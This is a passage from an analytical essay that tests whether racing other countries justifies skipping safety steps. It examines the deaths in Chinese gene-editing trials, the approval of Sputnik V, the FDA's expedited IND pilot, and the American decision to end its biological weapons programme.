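The ethics committee noticed that the toxicology was inadequate and asked the researchers for more, but approved the trial without getting it. When the monkey report was ready, it showed that all four animals had moderate-to-severe liver damage and that one on a high dose also had kidney damage, as Palmgren (2026) reports in *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*. According to the city's investigators, Qiu's team did not promptly pass the report on to the doctor in charge of the trial, and nobody acted on it.

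The therapy's design made the dose a particular worry. The base editor was too big for one virus, so the researchers split it between two, and both had to reach the same neuron. They injected trillions of viral particles into the girl's spinal fluid. She developed a fever and kidney failure, and died of thrombotic microangiopathy, a condition in which clots form in small blood vessels and organs fail. Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told BioNews that the amount of virus was far more likely than the editing to have killed her.

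Waiting for the monkey report would have caused almost no delay, because it was ready weeks before the injection. Premise 3 of the race argument, that safety steps cause delay and the delay decides the outcome, was false here. But acting on the report might well have caused delay, since the team would have had to lower the dose, change the design or give up.

The consent form was also deficient, as it warned of serious complications but did not make the risk of death prominent. Qiu had told the parents there would be "no safety catastrophes", according to McCarthy's CNN report *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, which draws on the Science investigation.

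The parents paid for most of this. The city's investigators counted 5.34 million yuan in donations, of which 3.46 million went to the company in Guangzhou that made the viruses, 1.38 million to the company in Sichuan that ran the large-animal tests whose warning went astray, and the rest to an educational foundation. The parents also gave members of the team money and presents worth about 1.06 million yuan. Most of that went to Yang, a researcher at the hospital and the paper's first author, who took 900,000 yuan and some expensive liquor. Qiu took liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan. The recipients have since returned the gifts or handed them to the authorities.

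In *The M Case*, the bioethicist Renzong Qiu (2026), who shares a surname with the scientist, wrote in August that the family's money had gone to the scientist's own company and the companies of his colleagues. The city did not report who owns the two companies, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Qiu also called the ethics committee a rubber stamp. This seems slightly unfair because the committee did ask for the missing data, although asking and then approving anyway protects a patient no better than a rubber stamp would.

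The committee was poorly placed to reject the trial. Its chair was a vice president of the hospital, and the doctor who led the trial headed the hospital's research department. Rejecting it would have meant overruling a senior colleague on a project that could make the hospital famous.

After the girl died, Qiu's team kept revising its paper for Nature but never added her death or the monkey report. The journal's deputy editor told Retraction Watch that nobody had informed the journal of a human trial. The city's experts found no fabricated data, but found that the paper described different methods from those the team had used. When the paper came out, Chinese media celebrated it as a world-class breakthrough, and the parents learned that the researchers had left their daughter out of it.

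At first the authorities only fined the hospital, which gave the trial's lead doctor a verbal warning. In November 2026, after worldwide news coverage, officials dismissed Qiu and Yang and barred them from state science projects for five years. The lead doctor lost his post as head of research and was demoted two grades. The chair of the ethics committee received a serious warning from the Communist Party, and the head of the committee's office lost that job.

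There is little evidence that a race with another country caused any of this. Qiu was one of several researchers around the world trying to build custom base editors, and Lovell-Badge thought the hospital might have been too keen to be first to treat a brain disease this way. A month before the girl's injection, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, the first custom base-editing treatment, but they did not announce it until May 2025, after the girl had died, so the Shanghai team was not reacting to that news. The project began at the request of two parents, who funded it.

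The Philadelphia case also suggests that national review doesn't necessarily slow a trial. The doctors there developed their therapy in about six months, including tests in animals, and the FDA cleared it within a week, while the Shanghai project took 20 months without national review. The risk in Philadelphia was also easier to justify, because the baby had a metabolic disease that could have killed him. The Shanghai trial killed its only patient and produced no therapy, so it is poor evidence that China gets ahead by skipping toxicology.

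### A boy with muscular dystrophy

On 5 August 2026, after a months-long investigation by STAT, the Shanghai company HuidaGene disclosed that a child had died a year earlier in its trial of a gene-editing therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The child was the fourth and last patient in the trial and received a high dose. The company attributed the death to acute respiratory distress, part of a severe immune reaction to the therapy, according to The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026).

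The evidence that anyone skipped a safety step is weaker in this case. The company said the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies had received a report of the death on time. In the girl's case the researchers ignored a warning from animal tests, but nothing public indicates that they did so here. A similar death had also occurred in a US trial that the FDA had cleared. In 2022 Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old with Duchenne, died of respiratory distress after a high dose of virus carrying a custom CRISPR therapy.

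The missing step was disclosure. Horgan's sponsor made his death public within weeks, and his doctors published a full analysis the next year. HuidaGene submitted its analysis to a journal in January 2026, and Cell published it that October. The database of SCGE, an American research programme on genome editing, lists the trial as complete but has no results. The girl in Shanghai had died five months before the boy, after a different therapy that also used a high dose of virus. HuidaGene's doctors might have treated him anyway, since the danger of high doses was already well known, but they should have had the chance to consider her case.

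Rivalry with the United States does not explain this trial well. STAT's *Second death in Chinese clinical trial rekindles debate on safety* (2026) reports that similar American efforts had stalled because of technical problems. STAT's *In wake of boy’s death, gene editing experts dissect Huidagene’s decisions* (2026) reports that American companies had largely abandoned the strategy. But the company did have an American audience to impress, since its chief executive presented results from the first two patients at the main American gene therapy conference a few months before the boy died.

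A third person died in a hospital trial that aimed to cure autoimmune disease. Cross (2026), in *Three deaths in China shake trust*, writes that all three groups were competing to be first with a new treatment. Scientists and companies can compete to be first without help from their governments, and they do so within countries as well as between them.

Marty Makary, a former head of the FDA, called the number of early trials starting in China the biggest threat the United States faces in medicines. Caixin's *基因编辑患儿死亡事件引美方关注 两众议员提议加强中国临床试验数据审查* (2026) reports that two members of Congress responded to the deaths by proposing closer scrutiny of Chinese trial data. If foreign regulators stop trusting data from fast trials, a company that hurried may have to repeat the work, a risk the race argument leaves out.

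### The hospital route

All three deaths happened in investigator-initiated trials, which exist in many countries. In the United States, though, a researcher who wants to test an unapproved gene therapy in a patient still needs clearance from the FDA. In China, until May 2026, a trial could go ahead as follows:

1. A doctor, often with a company that supplies the therapy, writes a plan.
2. The hospital's scientific committee checks whether the plan makes sense.
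3. The hospital's ethics committee weighs the risks and may ask for changes.
4. The hospital registers the study, and the doctors begin.

The national drug regulator examines the manufacturing, the animal data and the starting dose only if the company later applies to develop the therapy as a drug. Safety review before the trial therefore depends on the two committees, whose members usually work for the hospital that wants to run it.

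The hospital route exists partly because Chinese officials treated cell and gene therapies as medical techniques as well as drugs. The lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues trace the separate tracks to 2015 rules on stem cell research. CNN's McCarthy cites an analysis by Chinese researchers which found that more than 1,000 hospital trials of these therapies have enrolled over 30,000 people since 2015. That is about twice as many people as in trials under the national regulator.

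The state had several reasons to encourage this. Doctors can quickly find out whether an idea works in people, which is valuable for rare diseases that few companies want to invest in. Companies get early human data to show investors and foreign buyers. HuidaGene, for example, paid for its own trial. Shanghai's government had its own plan to promote gene therapy from 2023 to 2025, while Qiu's team was preparing and running its trial, so the officials who investigated the girl's death were investigating an industry their city was trying to build.

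### The rules since May 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new rules for these trials in September 2025, before the girl's death became public, and they took effect on 1 May 2026. The *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), usually known as Order 818, puts the National Health Commission, the health ministry, in charge of hospital trials of new biomedical techniques. Only top-tier hospitals may run them. The researchers must finish laboratory and animal safety work first, get approval from the hospital's committees and file the study with the commission. They must report serious adverse reactions and may not charge patients for taking part.

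Had these rules been in force in January 2025, the Shanghai committee's approval would have broken a national rule, and a filing would have alerted somebody outside the hospital. That might have been enough to change the outcome. But filing is weaker than FDA clearance, because the commission can step in after it receives the papers but does not have to approve them before the trial starts. The committee had also recognised that the toxicology was missing, so it was not ignorant of the requirement. It is unclear whether the ban on charging patients would cover parents who donate to the research. Calvin Ho, a law professor at Monash University, told CNN it was speculation whether better governance would have changed the outcome.

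Order 818 also gives hospitals and companies more reason to hurry, because a finished trial can now lead to revenue sooner. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026) explains that the health ministry can now approve a therapy for sale in hospitals without the usual drug registration. Officials seem aware of the danger. In April 2026 the National Health Commission published draft rules to stop institutions from profiting from experimental treatment, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). Order 818 promises both to encourage this research and to give safety the same weight as development. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025) likens it to a powerful engine with a sensitive brake. Development is easier to measure than safety, however, because trials and approvals appear in official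 statistics and a trial that a committee rightly refused does not.

### Jesse Gelsinger

In July 2017, while his own trial was under way, He Jiankui showed an American conference a slide of an old magazine article about the death of Jesse Gelsinger. He warned the audience that a single failure might end the field of heritable editing. Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. Doctors infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. Four days later he died of a severe immune reaction to the virus.

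Gelsinger's case is uncomfortably similar to the Shanghai case. FDA investigators found that the doctors had treated him although his ammonia level was above their own plan's limit. They had also not promptly told the agency about serious side effects in earlier patients that should have stopped the trial. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus at higher doses. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the work, and the university held shares in it.

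The United States dominated gene therapy in 1999, with no rival state close behind, and no American official needed the Philadelphia trial to succeed before a foreign one did. The case shows that researchers can ignore warnings from animal studies, weaken consent and withhold bad news without a race between states. It does not show that competition is harmless, because American laboratories and companies did compete with one another.

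The FDA and a federal advisory panel had both examined the Philadelphia trial's plan, whereas the Shanghai trial had no national reviewers. But reviewers could not act on side effects that nobody reported, and underreporting was common. After Gelsinger's death, the National Institutes of Health asked other researchers using the same type of virus for their records. The rules required prompt reporting, but the researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

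American newspapers reported Gelsinger's death within weeks, and the FDA suspended the institute's human trials in January 2000. The public learned of the girl in Shanghai almost 16 months after she died, and only because her parents talked to a journalist.

### Which explanation fits

The idea that the Chinese state directed these trials has the least support. An official project would probably have had state money, a deadline and some protection for the people who ran it. In the Shanghai trial, the parents paid, and the city dismissed Qiu Zilong. A court jailed He Jiankui. These punishments are weak evidence, however, because they came after foreign publicity. Officials who knew about the girl's death in 2025 were content with a small fine.

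National rivalry could still have had an indirect effect through industrial policy. A government that wants its companies to catch up might let hospitals test new therapies without national review. Years later, a hospital might skip a step that a national reviewer would have required, even if nobody there is thinking about the United States. The large number of hospital trials and HuidaGene's use of this route fit this explanation. McCarthy reports that observers think Beijing may hesitate to tighten the rules further because it doesn't want to slow down in a global competition.

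But lax oversight in China is older than its biotechnology boom. The journalist Jane Qiu (2026), in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, recalls that patients were flocking to China for unproven stem cell treatments in 2006, when Chinese drug companies mostly copied existing drugs. About a decade later, hospitals were selling unproven immunotherapies. In 2016 Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with cancer, died after his family spent its savings on one he had found through an internet search, and the health ministry stepped in. Those hospitals wanted patients' money and were not competing with anyone abroad. The hospital route may therefore reflect a long-standing tolerance for experiments as much as a newer wish to win.

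The best direct evidence is for personal prestige and money as motives: the cash and liquor in Shanghai, the paper in Nature, and He Jiankui's comparison of his own work with a Nobel-winning discovery. But ambition is common among scientists everywhere, including careful ones, so it cannot by itself explain why these projects reached a patient.

Weak hospital review helps explain why safety steps were skipped. He Jiankui needed a hospital committee's approval and either got it from a friendly chair or forged it. In Shanghai, the committee gave way on the one document that might have saved the girl. Weak review and personal greed are also the most convenient explanations for officials, because they blame a few people in one institution rather than national policy. The city's investigators did not publicly ask why a hospital could approve a world-first experiment on a child's brain by itself.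 Ambition and weak review are enough to explain the Shanghai case, but national policy mattered because it left nobody to catch the committee's mistake.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The minutes of the ethics committee's meeting on 2 January 2025 would be the most useful document. If members discussed foreign competitors or a priority set by the city, national competition had some effect on the decision. If they deferred to a senior colleague, weak review is the better explanation. The researchers' messages from February 2025 might also show whether they withheld the monkey report on purpose or failed to send it. The city has not published the minutes or the messages.

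Comparing trials would help show whether competition with other countries or personal reward better explains the skipped steps. If competition matters, Chinese hospitals would likely skip more steps for therapies that American companies are also close to testing than for therapies nobody else is working on. Approvals would also likely speed up after a foreign team announces progress. If personal rewards matter more, skipped steps would likely be more common in trials where researchers own shares or take money from patients, whatever foreign teams are doing.

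The new rules allow a rough test of why safety steps were skipped. If the hospital route was the main cause, omissions should become rarer in trials that began after May 2026, even though China's rivalry with the United States is as intense as before. If ambitious researchers and deferential committees were the main cause, omissions should continue in trials that have a filing number. This comparison requires an accurate count of deaths, but several researchers told Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose adverse events.

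## Speed and safety in COVID-19 vaccines and early clinical trials

Premise 3 of the race argument, that safety steps use up the time that decides the outcome, was false in Shanghai, but nobody there was clearly racing another country. In 2020 governments openly competed for a COVID-19 vaccine while the disease killed thousands of people every day, so if premise 3 holds anywhere in biotechnology, it should hold for these vaccines.

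### Three ways to go faster

A developer can save time by running steps in parallel. Companies normally wait until trials succeed before building a factory, in case the vaccine doesn't work, but they can build during the trials if someone is willing to risk the money. In a hypothetical case, suppose a factory costs $500 million and takes a year to build, and the vaccine has a one-in-four chance of working. Building early would waste $375 million on average but bring a successful vaccine to the public up to a year sooner. The extra risk is financial, provided that nobody outside the trials receives a dose until the results are in.

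Developers and regulators can save time by starting some steps earlier, such as building the factory, or by removing delays that protect nobody, such as the weeks a contract waits for legal review. They can also drop a step that detects harm, such as a toxicity study. Only dropping such a step trades safety for time, so only that choice needs to be justified by the race between states. An official who could still save a year by building the factory earlier has not shown that the toxicity study is causing the delay.

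Doing steps in parallel can lead to one being skipped if people stop requiring the last result before going ahead. The Shanghai ethics committee's early approval, for example, might have been harmless if the committee had made it conditional on the monkey report.

### Russia registers first

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to register a COVID-19 vaccine. Its backers called it Sputnik V, after the satellite that the Soviet Union put into orbit ahead of the Americans in 1957. The vaccine uses two modified cold viruses, one for each dose, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body.

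Moscow's Gamaleya Institute, which developed Sputnik V, had apparently tested it on just 76 people and had published no data from animals or humans, according to Chemistry World's *Sputnik V to be approved without large human trial data*. The volunteers were split between two studies. In each, nine people received only the first component, nine only the second, and 20 both, according to the review *Next-Generation Adenoviral Vector-Based Vaccines for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2*. So only 40 people had taken the full course that Russia was registering. The institute did test the vaccine's toxicity in mice, rabbits and primates, but never published the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

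A group of 76 is too small to reveal most dangers. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nobody among n people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. That is about one in 25 for 76 people, and one in 5,500 for the 16,501 people Gamaleya later assigned to the vaccine in its phase 3 trial.

The association that represents organisers of international trials in Russia asked the government to wait for more tests, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. An official at the health watchdog replied that several hundred volunteers had taken the vaccine without serious reactions, far more than the 76 in the trials. Svetlana Zavidova, who heads the association, said Russia's system for monitoring side effects was "not the best" (Callaway, 2020, *Russia's Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*). Monitoring matters more for a vaccine without a phase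 3 trial, because doctors then have to find the uncommon side effects among the public.

Russian officials planned to vaccinate tens of thousands of people before any phase 3 data arrived, according to Live Science's *Russia approves 'Sputnik V' COVID-19 vaccine with little human testing*. However, the registration certificate gave 1 January 2021 as the date for general circulation, according to The Moscow Times. The phase 3 trial was due to start the day after registration but began about four weeks later.

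### China and the United States

China moved even earlier, with less publicity. In June 2020 it allowed its armed forces to use a vaccine from the company CanSino. In July it began giving vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac to medical workers, border staff and others under emergency rules, and by November Sinopharm said nearly a million people had received its vaccines. China had very few cases of COVID-19 by then, so these people benefited less than people in Moscow or New York would have. The companies had to run phase 3 trials abroad to find enough infections.

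The United States relied mainly on doing steps in parallel. Under Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Some of these bets failed. The government promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine that produced a weak response in older people, reached Europe two years late and was never authorised in the United States. Moderna also began human trials quickly, in March 2020, partly by relying on toxicity studies of earlier vaccines it had made with the same technology.

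The FDA kept the phase 3 trials and added a waiting period. In October 2020 it told companies that at least half of their trial participants should have two months of follow-up after the last dose before it would authorise a vaccine. Side effects from vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The rule made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November almost impossible. White House officials held it up for about two weeks, and President Trump called it a "political hit job". Nine competing vaccine companies had already promised not to apply without phase 3 results, which suggests that rivals can sometimes agree to hold back even when they could gain a great deal by being first.

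The waiting period delayed the vaccine less than one might have expected from the argument over it. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced their first efficacy result on 9 November and had the two months of safety data nine days later. The full delay was perhaps a few weeks, because after talks with the FDA the companies had dropped an earlier analysis that might have produced a result in October. Those weeks mattered, since more than a thousand Americans were dying every day, but production continued during the wait, so doses were ready when authorisation came in December.

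| | Sputnik V | Sinopharm (Beijing) | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permitted outside trials | August 2020, Russia | July 2020, China | December 2020, Britain | December 2020, United States |
| Phase 3 results by then | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People in phase 3 | About 22,000 | About 40,000 | About 44,000 | About 30,000 |
| Efficacy against illness | 92% | 78% | 95% | 94% |
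| WHO emergency listing | None; review stalled | May 2021 | December 2020 | April 2021 |

### How the gamble turned out

Sputnik V was 91.6 per cent effective against COVID-19 in interim phase 3 results, according to *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. In the trial, 16 of the 14,964 people who received the vaccine fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 62 of the 4,902 who received the placebo. Serious medical problems were no more common in the vaccine group, where 45 people had them, than in the placebo group, which was a third of the size and had 23. *Mix-and-Match COVID-19 Vaccinations (Heterologous Boost)* reports that an independent committee attributed none of these problems to the vaccine. However, outside scientists suspected duplicated results in the paper on the first 76 volunteers, according to the review *Recent Update of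 COVID-19 Vaccines*.

The efficacy figures for different vaccines are only loosely comparable. The Russian researchers counted cases from 21 days after the first dose, while Pfizer and BioNTech counted from a week after the second, and the trials ran in different countries at different stages of the epidemic. But Sputnik V was clearly a good vaccine, and calling the Russian decision a medical disaster would be unfair.

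The good result does not show that the decision was right, because nobody could have known it in August 2020. Other vaccines with promising early results did badly in larger trials that winter. According to Meduza (2020), some people defended the early approval by arguing that Gamaleya's work on a vaccine against MERS, a related disease, had given it a head start. That was a reason for optimism, although the MERS vaccine had not finished its trials either.

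Even a full phase 3 trial can miss rare side effects. In April 2021, American regulators paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. The vaccine uses the same type of carrier virus as Sputnik V's first dose. Regulators could detect so few cases only because American doctors reported them.

### What Russia gained by registering first

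Russia registered Sputnik V nearly four months before any Western country authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, but its lead in vaccination was much smaller. Moscow opened its vaccination clinics to teachers, doctors and social workers on 5 December 2020, three days before Britain began its programme and nine days before the United States did. Russian officials had spoken of making 30 million doses by the end of the year, but by November they expected about two million. Factories had trouble growing the second of the vaccine's two viruses, a problem that waiving trials could not solve.

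Whether the regulator's inequality, (q − p) × V > R, holds depends on which prize V describes. Dropping phase 3 made Russia almost certain to register a vaccine first, but it barely changed the chance of being first to vaccinate a population, because production limited how fast people could be vaccinated. Premise 3 therefore holds for registration but not for vaccination, which is what saved lives.

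Russia did gain attention and orders. On the day of registration, the head of the state investment fund behind the vaccine said that 20 countries wanted more than a billion doses. Roughly 15 countries had approved Sputnik V when The Lancet published the phase 3 results in February 2021. More than 50 had approved it by the end of March, and about 70 eventually did. This suggests that the evidence persuaded foreign governments more than the early registration did, though a shortage of every other vaccine must also have encouraged approvals.

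Deliveries disappointed many buyers. By September 2021 Russia had exported about 5 per cent of the roughly one billion doses it had promised, according to the data company Airfinity. China, which had less effective vaccines but much larger factories, said it had supplied about two billion doses by the end of that year. The United States kept nearly all of its early production, so it was not first in exports either. Pfizer, which waited for phase 3 results, sold about $37 billion worth of vaccine in 2021.

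In a Levada Center poll in February 2021, 62 per cent of Russians said they did not want Sputnik V, most often because they feared side effects. By July, only about one in eight Russians had completed vaccination, compared with nearly half of Americans. At the end of 2021, the share was about half in Russia, just over 60 per cent in the United States and about 85 per cent in China.

China also gave its vaccines to people before phase 3 results arrived and still vaccinated most of its population, which is evidence against the conclusion that skipping phase 3 destroyed public trust. However, China's high uptake was partly due to heavy pressure from local officials, and Russians already distrusted their government and its medicines before 2020. Russia's early registration may have made that distrust worse, and it gave sceptics a sound argument, but the comparison can't show how much difference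 it made.

Other confounders affect the foreign approvals. Politics influenced European attitudes to a Russian vaccine, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most remaining interest in it. WHO's review stalled after inspectors found problems at a factory in Ufa, a manufacturing fault that a larger trial would not have prevented. The record is enough to refute the claim that skipping phase 3 was necessary to win, but with four or five vaccines and so many differences between the countries, it is not enough to measure exactly how much countries lost by skipping it.

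### Operation TrialBlazer

Nobody in Washington proposes to approve medicines on the strength of 76 volunteers. Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS published in June 2026 partly as an answer to China, concerns the period before and during the first human trial. A new drug passes through these stages in the United States:

1. The company may ask the FDA for an advisory meeting, for which it often waits up to 60 days.
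2. It completes its laboratory, animal and manufacturing work and submits an investigational new drug application, which is a request to begin testing in people. On average this happens 380 days after the company asked for the meeting.
3. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it finds a serious problem, it imposes a clinical hold, which stops the trial from starting.
4. Ethics review and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols.

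Waiting for the FDA meeting accounts for at most 60 days of the 380-day average, or about a sixth. Companies spend the rest on work that makes a first trial reasonably safe, and on some that HHS thinks they could do later. The shortest and longest times differ by almost 700 days, which HHS attributes to the variety of drugs and the companies' differing experience.

HHS describes the 30-day US review as comparable to China's and Australia's, but the countries differ in how quickly trials start. A company in China must commit to starting its trial within 12 weeks of applying, and trials in Australia can begin within 70 days of a final plan. Australia's example weakens the argument that trial speed is a matter of national survival, since few Americans would consider it dangerous to lose a trial to Australia. Australia lets ethics committees review most early trials without a full national assessment,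 but its regulator examines the riskiest biological products itself.

HHS hopes to save companies 6 to 12 months, mainly by telling them what a first trial requires, and promises to do so "without compromising the privacy, safety or ethical standards" that Americans expect. It also acknowledges that China's investigator-initiated trials, the hospital route on which the 2025 deaths occurred, gain flexibility "with some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". HHS wrote this a month before the first of those deaths became public. It should have separated the speed that comes from these tradeoffs from the rest of China's lead when it described the gap it wants to close. Instead, it goes on to complain that comparable American trials might wait years.

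### The expedited pilot

The most ambitious measure is the Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot, which tests a new procedure. Under the original proposal, the FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), a company would work with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research firm, as an outside reviewer to advise on the animal data, the manufacturing and the trial plan. The company could show the FDA each part as it was ready, and the ethics committee and the hospital's lawyers could begin work before the FDA had finished. The FDA would still make every decision, including whether to stop a trial.

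Much of this is the method Warp Speed used, applied to contracting and ethics review instead of factories. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, reports that the 30-day review will not change, and that FDA officials see some of the biggest time savings in ethics review and contracting. If the application fails, the company will have paid for contracts it doesn't need.

Officials created a subtler danger at an August webinar when they promised to "stay true" to the advice they give along the way. If the FDA approves of a starting dose in March and a monkey falls ill in June, a reviewer who feels bound by the March advice will find it harder to change course. The pilot will remain ordinary parallel work only if late results can still overturn early advice.

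HHS and the FDA have also announced measures outside the pilot. Sorted by the way in which each saves time, they look like this:

| Measure | How it saves time | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FDA feedback on parts of an application as they are ready | Parallel work | Early advice hardens before later results arrive |
| Ethics review and hospital contracts during FDA review | Parallel work | A committee approves without the full animal data |
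| One ethics review for a trial at many hospitals | Removes repetition | One committee's oversight affects every hospital |
| Data on a drug's shelf life only for the length of the trial | Removes unneeded work | Little, unless the trial overruns |
| A telephone line and a tracker for changes to trial plans | Removes waiting | Little |
| Reusing data from a similar product | Depends on the product | The new product differs in a way that matters |
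| Animal tests in one species instead of two, for some drugs | Depends on the drug | The second species would have shown a harm |
| Computer models instead of animal toxicity studies to set some first doses | Depends on the drug | The model leaves out a dangerous reaction |
| One main trial, with supporting evidence, instead of two | Drops a step, chiefly a test of benefit | Fewer patients, so rare harms stay hidden |

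Only the measures marked "depends" could drop a step that finds harm. In 2006, six men in London suffered organ failure after taking an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Afterwards, regulators encouraged companies to calculate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people and to start there. The modelling that the FDA now wants to encourage is mainly for antibodies, and for them it could be safer than the animal study it replaces.

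In the Shanghai gene therapy case, the monkeys did show warning signs, whereas a model of how a drug binds to its target would probably not have predicted a reaction to a high dose of virus. The same reform can therefore improve testing for antibodies but weaken it for gene editors, so regulators have to decide product by product.

### Supporters and critics

Some supporters fully accept the competitive case. On the day the plan launched, Esther Krofah of the Milken Institute, an American think tank, applauded it as a way to sustain American leadership (*Statement on HHS-Wide Effort to Strengthen American Leadership in Clinical Trials*, 2026). ACRO, which represents contract research firms, also wants the pilot to succeed, and its members could become paid reviewers. But it expects "a considerable challenge" in making American trials more attractive than Chinese or Australian ones, and it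 asks the FDA to publish its timelines (ACRO, 2026).

The MRCT Center, a research group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital that works on the ethics of international trials, strongly supports faster first trials if the evidence required stays the same. MRCT Center (2026) argues that a fast application should differ from an ordinary one only in its process and sequence. This is almost the same as the distinction between doing work in parallel and dropping a safety step. The center would start with simple, well-understood drugs and admit cell and gene therapies later. According to Wicks, the FDA has mentioned cell and gene therapies as a possible area of interest from the start. These therapies probably have the most to gain from extra advice, but a mistaken shortcut would also do the most harm with them.

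The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit group that studies the safety of medical products, opposes the pilot as proposed. Its *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) disputes premise 3. The FDA's main drug centre put only 125 of the 1,410 first applications it received in the 2013 financial year on hold, or 8.9 per cent, and more than half of those became active within a year. Innovative drugs then spend a median of about 8.3 years in clinical development, so even the full 12 months that HHS hopes to save would be less than an eighth of the total development time.

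These figures are more than a decade old and come from a centre that does not review gene therapies. They also do not address the FDA's main claim, that most of the delay occurs before the application and after the review. But they make it hard to argue that the US loses trials to China because of the FDA's own safety check.

The group also worries about financial conflicts of interest. The FDA expects companies to pay the outside reviewers directly once the pilot ends, and a reviewer who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. If the reviewer's institution also runs the trial and its ethics committee, it would be in much the same position as the Shanghai hospital that reviewed its own project. The MRCT Center supports outside review in principle but wants separate staff for advice and ethics review, and no payment that depends on approval.

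Leniency would be hard to detect in the pilot's results. The FDA hopes for fewer clinical holds, but holds could fall either because applications improve or because reviewers help companies present weak ones well. Only the trials' safety record could show which had happened, and phase 1 trials are so small that a difference might take years to appear.

Drug companies, which the pilot is supposed to help, doubt that it will save time. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that BIO, the main biotechnology lobby, thought the main risk was an extra layer of review, because the FDA might have to check both the reviewer's work and the underlying data. PhRMA asked what a paid adviser would add where the FDA had already given enough advice. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents gene and cell therapy companies, feared that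 the pilot might favour large firms.

Hiring more FDA reviewers would shorten the wait for a meeting without removing any test, but this simpler remedy gets less attention in the debate. The FDA concedes that its reviewers have long been short of resources, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration moves to increase early-stage clinical trials in boost to drugmakers* reports that a year of tumult at the health agencies had slowed approvals. China shortened its own queue partly by hiring reviewers.

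William Haseltine, a biotechnology entrepreneur, warns in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* that Washington is also considering elements of China's hospital route. Supporters want to match Chinese speed, while critics say the change would remove the oversight that protects patients. Adopting them would be a much larger step than the pilot, which leaves the FDA's veto in place.

### Does an earlier first trial win anything?

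The FDA offers little evidence that early speed decides the outcome. It argues that companies which reach their first human trial faster have a material advantage, and suggests that early human data may help them attract partners and money. That is plausible, but promising drugs probably also move faster because investors already like them. In the same document, the FDA reports that 70 per cent of the novel drugs it approved in 2025 reached American patients before those in any other country. Losing phase 1 trials to China has not yet deprived American patients of early access, although jobs and fees may well have moved.

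Governments can encourage companies to run trials at home without changing the tests. Negotiators have discussed lower fees for companies that develop drugs in the United States and higher fees for applications without American trial data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Some members of Congress want to stop the FDA from considering certain Chinese data. That might force companies to repeat trials, which would slow the drugs that the roadmap is meant to speed up.

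The FDA launched the pilot on 15 September and took applications until 30 October (FDA, 2026). In November its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reported significant interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, but by late that month the agency had not named any participants on its programme page. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the FDA would choose the outside reviewers by the end of the year and receive the first applications in 2027, so nobody will know before then whether the pilot saves any time.

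## Biological weapons: the Soviet programme and the American renunciation

The argument for being first should be strongest for biological weapons, because the rivals are enemies who work in secret and a country that comes second may face an attack it cannot answer. In the vaccine race, a country that came second could still buy the winner's vaccine or make its own. Something close to an experiment took place during the Cold War. The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969, and about two years later the Soviet Union secretly decided to expand its own programme enormously.

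### Why the United States stopped

American scientists had worked on germ weapons since the Second World War, but by the late 1960s officials in Washington could not easily say what the weapons were for. In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected public criticism, which the Vietnam War was intensifying. National Security Council staff found no coherent national policy. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), President Richard Nixon said that the government had not reviewed the subject for more than 15 years.

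*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. Officials considered whether to keep weapons that kill, weapons that only make people ill, or nothing but research. Nixon's science advisers wanted to renounce all the weapons and destroy the stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, gave Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use.

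The military case for biological weapons was weak. Germs take days to make anyone ill and depend on the weather, so a commander could not rely on them to win a battle or to stay where he sent them. Nixon publicly warned of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that if anyone used germs on Americans, he would reply with nuclear weapons.

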